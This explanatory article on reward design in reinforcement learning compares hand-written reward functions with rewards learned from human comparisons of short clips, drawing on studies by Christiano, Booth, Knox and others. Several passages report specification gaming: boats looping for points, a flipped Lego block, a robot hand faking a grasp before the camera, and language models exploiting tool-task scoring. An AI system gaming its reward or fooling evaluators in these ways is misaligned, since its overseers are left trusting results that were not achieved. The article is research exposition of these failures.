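# Human comparisons of agent behaviour as an alternative to writing reward functions

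## The two methods and how they are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each step, and a learning algorithm gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train simulated robots that run and jump, and programs that beat Go champions. People still have to decide what earns reward. They can write a reward function, which is code that assigns a number to every step of behaviour. Alternatively, they can watch pairs of short recordings of the agent and say which of the two is better, and a statistical model then infers a reward function that would account for their choices.

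OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) sets the two side by side for one task, a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The hand-written version is six lines of Python. The robot's sensor readings arrive as an unlabelled list of numbers, so most of the code just picks out the relevant ones. The last line combines them:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × push + 0.05 × backward slide)

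"Push" measures how hard the three motors drive the joints in the direction they are already turning. Whoever writes this formula has to know what each reading represents, guess that these quantities matter, and choose weights that have no obvious right values. The formula has no term for a flip or a landing. It rewards spinning backwards, with a larger reward for doing so higher up, and the learning algorithm arrived at a flip by increasing the total.

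*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the comparison version in full. A person watches two clips of a second or two each and presses a key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". Giving about 900 answers took under an hour, while writing the reward code took two hours, and the team itself considered the backflip learned from comparisons more elegant. The person doesn't need to understand the sensors but does need to recognise the better attempt at a backflip, including early on, when both clips show a robot falling over.

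*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its case for learned rewards on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Separate experiments are needed to test whether evaluating an outcome is also easier than writing a good reward function.

### Reward and return

A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment: a cell in a grid, say, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text, distinguishes it from an observation, which may leave some of the world out. In each state the agent takes an action, and its policy is the rule by which it picks one. Running the policy for a while produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards along the way, the return is

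G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its effect is larger than it looks. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, works out that with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward averaged over chance events. People who write reward functions assign numbers to single steps, and even in very simple cases, numbers that each look sensible can add up to a bad ranking of behaviours. Knox gives the example of a car that earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that makes four stretches and then crashes has a return of +3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0, so the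 drive that crashes ranks higher. Knox and co-workers found that a crash also outranked staying parked under seven of the nine published self-driving reward functions they could check.

### Sparse goals and shaped rewards

Designers seldom remedy this by rewarding only the goal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward that matches the task exactly is often sparse, for example 1 upon success and 0 otherwise, and that algorithms struggle to learn from it. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an extreme case. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when this happens, but agents succeed so rarely that nearly every trajectory scores 0, and the algorithm cannot tell a slightly better attempt from a worse one.

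Designers add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, or use a denser score that is already available. For NetHack the usual choice is the game score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

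The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar loop in StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regrow. The agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again. In both games, agents could keep earning reward because the targets or shields came back. The CoastRunners reward might have caused no problem on a course where targets stay down, so reading the reward function alone will not always reveal the fault.

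A reward that describes the desired outcome can also fail. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This kind of failure is called "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", and it also occurs outside games and robotics. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that language models working with software tools exploited the scoring at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent, depending on the model.

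There is a form of shaping that provably avoids the problem. Suppose a designer wants to help an agent ride a bicycle to a goal and adds a bonus for staying balanced. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out the danger: the bonuses can add up to more than the goal is worth, and riding in circles becomes the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus. Their alternative gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and pays only for changes in it:

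F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, what remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from a given start, so the ranking of policies cannot change. With γ = 1, a full circle on the bicycle earns exactly nothing. Bonuses paid afresh at every step have no such guarantee, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that they can favour longer trajectories or a delayed finish. The safe form has existed since 1999, but of the eight self-driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox examined in detail, none used a recognised safe method.

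### From choices to a reward function

The comparison method needs a link between numbers and choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model. A neural network assigns a predicted reward to every step of a clip. Call the sums over the two clips S₁ and S₂. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

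Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit the answers people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

added up over all comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if they chose the second, the reverse. A tie counts as one half each, and a "can't tell" drops out of the data.

If the predicted sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If they chose the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes harder to bring the two sums closer or reverse their order. Equal sums give a probability of one half.

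People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when the answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair whose sums differ by 10 produces a loss of 10, large enough to distort the network's training. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that any answer is random. The predicted probability then never falls below 0.05, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

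The formula depends only on the difference between S₁ and S₂, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, however many comparisons are made. If both clips last k steps, adding a constant c to every step's reward raises both sums by k × c and leaves the difference unchanged. With clips of 25 steps and c = 1, the sums 2 and 1 become 27 and 26, and P is still 0.73.

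This doesn't matter if every episode lasts equally long, because the constant then shifts all returns by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. But if the agent's behaviour can end an episode, the constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy avoids the goal for ever, even though both reward functions predict the same answers to every comparison. Christiano and colleagues gave all their tasks a fixed length, which removes this problem, though their stated reason was that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the task.

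Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show more generally that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This is a problem only when those functions lead to different best policies. The formula also assumes that people in effect add up the good and bad things within a clip, which Knox and colleagues dispute.

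### What experimenters measure

Studies of the two methods use words like "better" and "easier" for quite different quantities, so it helps to know what can be concluded from each. For example, a person can find a comparison easy and still get it wrong, and an agent trained on many correct comparisons can still behave badly.

*Agreement with a true reward* is the share of comparisons in which a person picked the clip that scores higher on a measure the experimenter withholds. It can only be calculated for tasks that already have a trusted score, and those tasks don't need comparisons. The score may also depend on things no viewer could see, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for motor force from their robot tasks.

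*Rater agreement* can be measured without a true reward. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two people who agree on 80 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50, have a kappa of 0.6. If each of them calls 90 percent of trajectories "good", chance agreement is 82 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement yields a kappa slightly below zero. A high kappa shows that raters judge by a shared standard or make the same mistake. OpenAI reported a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Any number of people watching from that angle could have agreed that it had succeeded.

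*Rank correlation* applies when two methods each rank the same trajectories. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and the variant tau-b adjusts the divisor for ties. With four trajectories and one of the six pairs reversed, tau is 0.67. Tau doesn't reflect how large the differences between trajectories are. A reversal of two poor trajectories also lowers it as much as a reversal of the best two, though the second error is more likely to mislead an agent searching for the maximum.

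*Performance of the trained agent* is the measure closest to what users care about. The experimenter trains an agent on the written or learned reward and then scores it on the true one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metric separately from the training reward. Booth and colleagues found that the same reward function can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, so a poor result does not show whether the reward function or the algorithm is at fault.

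*Response time* is the number of seconds between when a question appears and when the judge answers it. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair. Response time is useful for estimating the cost of a thousand comparisons. It is an ambiguous sign of difficulty, because a judge may answer quickly when the choice is obvious or when bored, and part of the time is spent watching the clips.

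In *NASA-TLX*, people finish a task and then rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. The ratings measure how hard the work felt. People can find a task easy and still do it badly, and their ratings depend partly on what else they have just been doing.

*Reaction time on a secondary task* estimates mental load without asking people to report it. While judging clips, the person also responds to an occasional signal, such as a tone or a light. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. The method does not measure the quality of the judgements, and it cannot separate the effort of judging the robot from the effort of using a clumsy interface.

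## Thirty trained practitioners write a reward for a small gridworld

Examples like the CoastRunners boat are failures that somebody happened to notice, so they don't show how often reward functions go wrong. Booth and colleagues gave the same small task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and checked every reward function they submitted. In the hardest version of the task, fewer than half the submissions were correct.

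The team also surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function each of them had designed. Of these, 92 percent had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the numbers and tried again. The experiment recreates that routine on a problem small enough for a computer to work out the best behaviour, so the researchers could tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent had failed to learn.

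### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a grid with some internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

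A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward that matches the score exactly is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. Every learning algorithm the study offered could learn from this reward.

To count as experts, participants had to have researched reinforcement learning methods, used them in research, or passed a course that covered them in depth. They were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Each received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained from their final choices finished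 in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. They called a reward valid for a layout if this policy scored as well under the plain reward as the best policy did. If a reward fails this check, the reward itself is wrong, and a better learning algorithm would only bring the agent closer to the unintended behaviour.

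Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 percent) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47 percent) were valid when they were in opposite corners. Those 14 were 10 of the 18 written for the small grid and 4 of the 12 written for the large one. Luck may explain part of the drop. The software picked a new placement for each agent a participant trained, and only four of the twelve possible placements use opposite corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing one of those four. Still, the assignment was to write a reward that works for every placement, and [0, 0, 1, 1] works for all twelve.

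Though the task didn't require it, 97 percent of participants shaped their rewards, and on average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Half of them named a specific error at least once before making a change. One realised, for instance, that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would apply while the agent was on its way back to the water. Others guessed, such as Participant 28, who set three of the numbers by how good or bad each state seemed and chose "some arbitrary small value" for the fourth.

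Most participants (83 percent) set rewards by asking how good it is to be in each state. Only about 30 percent mentioned the reward accumulated over time, which is what the learning algorithm maximizes. Participant 23 noted that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, collecting reward instead of looking for food. Yet the reward this person submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are far apart.

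### Why drinking for ever wins

Participant 25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty should get the maximum, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. But according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which scores zero on the real task.

A rough calculation shows how this happens on the 4 × 4 grid, where food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. It ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and simplifies the single steps on which the agent starts or stops eating.

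An agent that stays at the water is always hungry. If it is also thirsty on a tenth of its steps, it earns on average 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. If constant drinking prevents thirst, it earns 0.3 per step.

An agent that does the task properly walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back. It becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, but sometimes this happens on the way to the food and it has to turn round. The chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty is 0.9³, or 73 percent, when the food is 3 steps away, and 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, when it is 9 steps away. The averages for a round trip, including abandoned trips, are as follows.

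| Per round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Steps walking out, only hungry (0.3 each) | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Steps eating, neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0 each) | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Steps walking back and drinking, hungry and thirsty (−1.0 each) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Total reward | 4.4 | −1.4 |
| Total steps | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Average reward per step | 0.32 | −0.08 |

With the food close by, the round trip earns 0.32 per step, slightly more than drinking. In the hard layout, where the food is far away, the round trip loses reward on average, while drinking earns at least 0.17 per step. Over a 200-step episode there, an agent that never eats scores at least 50 points more than one that makes the round trip. Under the plain reward, the round trip in the hard layout would earn about 0.23 per step and drinking would earn nothing.

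Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix the reward. In the hard layout, the round trip would then average −0.19 and drinking no worse than −0.1, because the agent loses a full point on each step of the walk back to the water. The −0.35 hardly matters, because a thirsty agent can't eat and so becomes hungry again one step later. Someone who considers only how good each state is would miss all of this, because the result depends on how many steps the agent spends in each state.

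### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A designer who works by trial and error judges a reward by the agent trained on it, so a reward can look good merely because it suits the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it beats an alternative in the setup where the designer tried it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of setups.

To measure how much the setup matters, they generated 5,196 versions of the four-number reward, leaving out those that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each version using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. They ranked the versions by the agents' true scores during training, then changed one setting, trained new agents and ranked the versions again.

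The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Kendall's tau-b was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the estimates, gave 0.11. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. A designer who finds by experiment which of two rewards works better therefore learns almost nothing about which will work better at a different discount factor. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents were free of hunger for about 6 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99, and for about 47 at 0.8.

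Some of the disagreement is noise, since two training runs with identical settings also differ. Another test by the same team gives an idea of how much. They trained agents on 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in easy layouts, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). One reward averaged 46 hunger-free steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap is still large, but noise had exaggerated it in the first result. The same kind of noise pushes every tau towards zero. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

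Of the 30 participants, 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Fifteen of these 22 (68 percent) had dropped a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. For example, participant 20 replaced [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] with [−5, 15, 5, 100], and hunger-free steps with DDQN fell from about 28 per episode to 0.2. The second reward divided by 100 is close to the first, so the larger numbers probably caused the drop.

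But the 68 percent depends on a lenient threshold. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Each participant also had several chances to exceed it, with several dropped rewards and three algorithms. The researchers ran this test with standard settings instead of the participants' own. The test shows that many people settled on a reward that a different algorithm handles badly, but not that tuning to their own algorithm was the cause.

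A research comparison of two algorithms may be unfair if someone tuned the reward using one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable aid to learning. Knox suggests plotting the return under each reward during training, so that a designer can see when it rises under the learning aid but not under the true reward.

### Beyond one gridworld

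Booth (2024) writes in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* that experts often write rewards that fail to express what they want "even in a trivial setting". The evidence comes from one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Engineers with years of practice might do better on it, though their real tasks involve more than four numbers and have no known correct answer to check against. No group compared trajectories instead of writing rewards, so the study can't show that comparing would have worked better. In the hardest layout, even a competent agent spends about three quarters of its time walking, so a short clip of it might look no better than one of an agent standing at the water.

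It is also unclear how much the training mattered. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to direct an agent in simple tasks by stating a goal and by assigning rewards. The participants strongly preferred stating goals but were about as accurate when assigning rewards.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how professionals design rewards, reviewing 19 published papers on self-driving and corresponding with their authors about the details. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaped rewards, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. One team reported that its car in a racing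 game failed to take the best line through the course partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues asked whether reward functions rank a crash above staying parked, and also calculated the crash rate at which each one makes driving no better than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0, as in an example from Knox's lectures. These returns rank the three outcomes correctly. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, still better than staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. The crash penalty would have to be about a million to lower it to one in 100,000.

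A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still rank above one that stayed parked, even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions they could check this way. Real-world safety matters for all of the nine except the one from the racing game.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an agent never to move, because a beginner crashes constantly. They suggest starting from a better driving policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, instead of keeping the penalty low. Both methods help the agent learn without changing the definition of good driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that reward design still gets too little attention in research on autonomous driving.

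### Treating the written reward as a clue

Some later work gives designers a score based on an expert's comparisons, and some has language models write the reward code. In an older line of research at the University of California, Berkeley, people still write the reward function, but it is not taken literally.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive straight in. Their method treats the reward she wrote as evidence about the reward she meant, given the surroundings she had in mind. If w is a candidate for the true reward and w̃ the one she wrote, the method assumes that

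P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected return, measured by w, of a robot that follows w̃ in the environment she designed for. A larger β corresponds to assuming she is more competent. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every candidate w.

Suppose two candidate reward functions differ only in the value they give lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. On a map without lava, both assign the same return to every path, so if they were equally probable beforehand, they remain so whatever reward the engineer wrote. The robot then plans for the worst plausible value at each step and drives around the lava.

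In simulated gridworlds with lava on 5 percent of the test map, robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The same caution would also make the robot avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a pot of gold. The experimenters supplied the flawed rewards themselves, and no human designers took part.

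Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts but not others. The results only partly fit the method's assumptions. The method assumes that a reward leads to good behaviour at least where the designer tested it, yet five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layout. It also assumes that designers' errors are independent and random, whereas most participants shared the habit of scoring single states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors as a problem for future work.

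*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same inference to make reward design easier. Normally a designer looks for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that improves behaviour in one environment often worsens it in another. The paper's method lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then infers a common reward that explains them all.

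The researchers tested this with 30 online participants on a gridworld and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the weights with sliders and could see the resulting path. Writing separate rewards took 51 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all environments. It also led to 70 percent less regret in new environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. In the gridworld study, average ratings for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Applying the researchers' inference to the rewards people had written for all environments at once improved the results, but separate rewards still did better, so the gain did not come from the inference alone.

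Gains were smaller in follow-up studies, averaging 26 percent less time and 44 percent less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant terrain types. When every environment contained all five types, people again had to balance them all at once, and the two methods performed about equally. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. More importantly, the experimenters showed participants the desired path and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was, which is a large part of the work in practice.

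A set of test environments can still leave out the one in which the reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for it. The program keeps a collection of rewards that the designer might have meant, given what she has written so far. It then samples new environments and estimates how much a further answer from her in each would narrow the collection. It shows her the most informative environment, and she revises her reward. In Hungry-Thirsty, such a program might have shown participant 25 the opposite-corner layout, with an agent standing at the water.

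He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Each expert revised a reward over four rounds, using environments chosen by the new method, at random, or by a rule that picked the most crowded roads. The researchers counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping, and rewards written with the new method led to the fewest on average. The crowded roads were less useful than expected because they tended to resemble one another, and earlier revisions had probably already dealt with their difficulties. The new method, by contrast, found a nearly empty road with two other cars on which the agent crashed.

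The violation counts miss some bad driving, such as tailgating. The experts also rated the cars' behaviour, and in some of the drives they judged worst, the car had broken none of the seven rules. The method needs a simulator that can produce the troublesome situation and a designer who recognises bad driving.

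## Contractors compare short clips of robots and Atari games

The program by He and Dragan helped designers find the roads on which their rewards failed, but the designers still had to write the rewards. Another line of research replaced written rewards with people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. The first studies used very small problems, but in 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Most of their judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

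### Early experiments with ranked behaviour

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method meant for training swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but often not what each robot should do. She then can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, but she can still tell a better run from a worse one. A robot runs a candidate policy, and an expert ranks the run against earlier ones. Software then fits a score to the rankings, based on how much time the robot spent in each kind of sensor and motor state. The robot tries out new policies on its own and shows the expert the one with the best mix of predicted score and novelty. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when it had no fitted score to filter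 out poor candidates.

In *APRIL* (2012), a follow-up by the same team, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked only whether the latest run beat the best one so far, and chose runs whose ranking would be informative. They tested this method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. In both cases, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

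In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli shortened the clips the expert has to watch. The two clips in each question start from the same state and can be as short as ten steps, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle-balancing task. The program also selects useful questions, for instance by drawing two policies that fit the answers so far and asking about a state where they would behave differently. On the car problem, 50 questions chosen by the better of their two selection methods worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked nearly alike. On the bicycle task, selecting the questions made little difference.

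In all three papers the expert was a program that either followed a preset rule, such as preferring the run that got closer to the goal, or compared each clip with a policy the researchers had designed by hand. The experiments show how few answers an algorithm can need when the answers follow a consistent rule, but not whether people can supply such answers.

### The training loop

The system of Christiano and colleagues repeats five steps, several of which run at the same time:

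1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current model predicts. The agent never receives the true score. The researchers even blacked out the score display in the Atari games.
2. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and picks pairs to show.
3. A person watches a pair and presses a key.
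4. Three neural networks, the reward predictors, adjust to fit the answers collected so far. On Atari they use only the latest 3,000, so that new answers carry enough weight.
5. The average of the three predictors, after rescaling, becomes the agent's new reward.

The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, estimate the probability that a person will prefer the first clip. The software then shows the person the pairs whose estimates have the highest variance. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they can't all be right, and an answer will help resolve the disagreement. If all three are 0.5, the variance is zero and the software is unlikely to choose the pair, even though the estimates give no indication of which clip is better.

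Christiano and colleagues call this selection rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind system was also more likely to succeed with random pairs. Rahtz suggests that the rule may favour strange clips over common situations, which would give the predictors too few answers about ordinary behaviour.

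The first comparisons used clips of an untrained agent acting at random. These made up a quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks and the first 500 on each Atari game. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps on the robot tasks. This schedule was a compromise between giving the agent a decent reward from the start and collecting new comparisons when it began to do new things.

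The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". In a task where a cart balances a pendulum, the answer is "tie" if the pendulum has fallen in both clips, and often "can't tell" if a pendulum is off the side of the screen. Rahtz successfully trained agents on simple tasks without the assumption that a tenth of all answers are random.

### What the contractors judged

Contractors gave 700 answers for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. At three to five seconds per answer, this took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played. They had to judge only what happened in the clip, so an agent got no credit for being on a later level or having more lives. A clip that began after the agent's death counted as average play, and one that might include the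 death counted as bad.

The instructions also told contractors what counted as good behaviour. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, moving to the right came first and height was the tiebreaker. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed second. For Reacher, an arm that must keep its tip near a target, being close for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a moderate distance throughout.

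These rules do part of what a reward function does, because someone who knew the task had already decided what matters and in which order. With comparisons, nobody had to translate "upright" into joint angles and give it a weight. The experiment therefore shows that lay people can apply a standard they are given, but not that they can define one. Later research has kept the practice. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the researchers themselves judged 1.5-second clips under similar rules, which for one walking robot put being upright first and moving faster second.

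### Results with human and simulated labels

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on answers from a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Later researchers have tested how well such programs substitute for people.

On all eight robot tasks, 700 labels were enough for agents to come close to those trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, where human labels did better. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is odd, because the labels contain no information that isn't in that reward. The researchers suspect that the learned reward is better shaped, because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the conference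 version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and a training setting that encourages exploration.

The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the game score on Beam Rider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched the score-trained agents. The 5,500 human labels usually did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40 percent fewer.

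Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons for this gap: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and they worked at irregular times, so labels bunched up at certain stages of training. Better scheduling might remove the last problem, which is unrelated to the quality of the contractors' judgement.

The labels for each game cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage. Halving their number would have saved $18, less than the roughly $25 spent on a day of computing. The contractors saw under 1 percent of what the agents did, according to Christiano and colleagues, or around 0.1 percent, according to Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the same work.

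Each curve for human feedback comes from a single training run, while the others average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Results also varied more between runs with learned rewards than with the true reward. A human curve that ends slightly above or below a simulated one on a particular task may therefore be due to chance. The broader finding, that agents can learn most of these tasks from a few hours of human answers, is better supported because it recurs across many tasks. On Reacher and on Cheetah, a running robot, one of the researchers provided the labels because time was short.

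### Ant, Enduro and Qbert

On Ant, the human labels clearly beat the simulated ones. The researchers credit the instruction to put "standing upright" first, which proved to be useful reward shaping. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less, so the contractors and the program were applying different standards. A program that put upright posture first might have done just as well, so the result is better evidence of the effect of the instructions' wording than of the value of human judgement.

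In Enduro, a racing game, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that moves at random seldom overtakes any, so an algorithm that learns from the score gets little feedback. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent made progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game score with A3C, a closely related algorithm. This time the shaping came from the contractors, whose instructions mentioned only passing and being passed. It made up for a weakness of A3C in particular, since another algorithm, DQN, reached comparable results from the score alone.

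A preference for getting close to other cars resembles the progress bonuses that designers write by hand, and it could go wrong in the same way if the agent learned to stay behind a car without passing. But the contractors kept comparing clips as the agent improved, so they could favour those in which it overtook.

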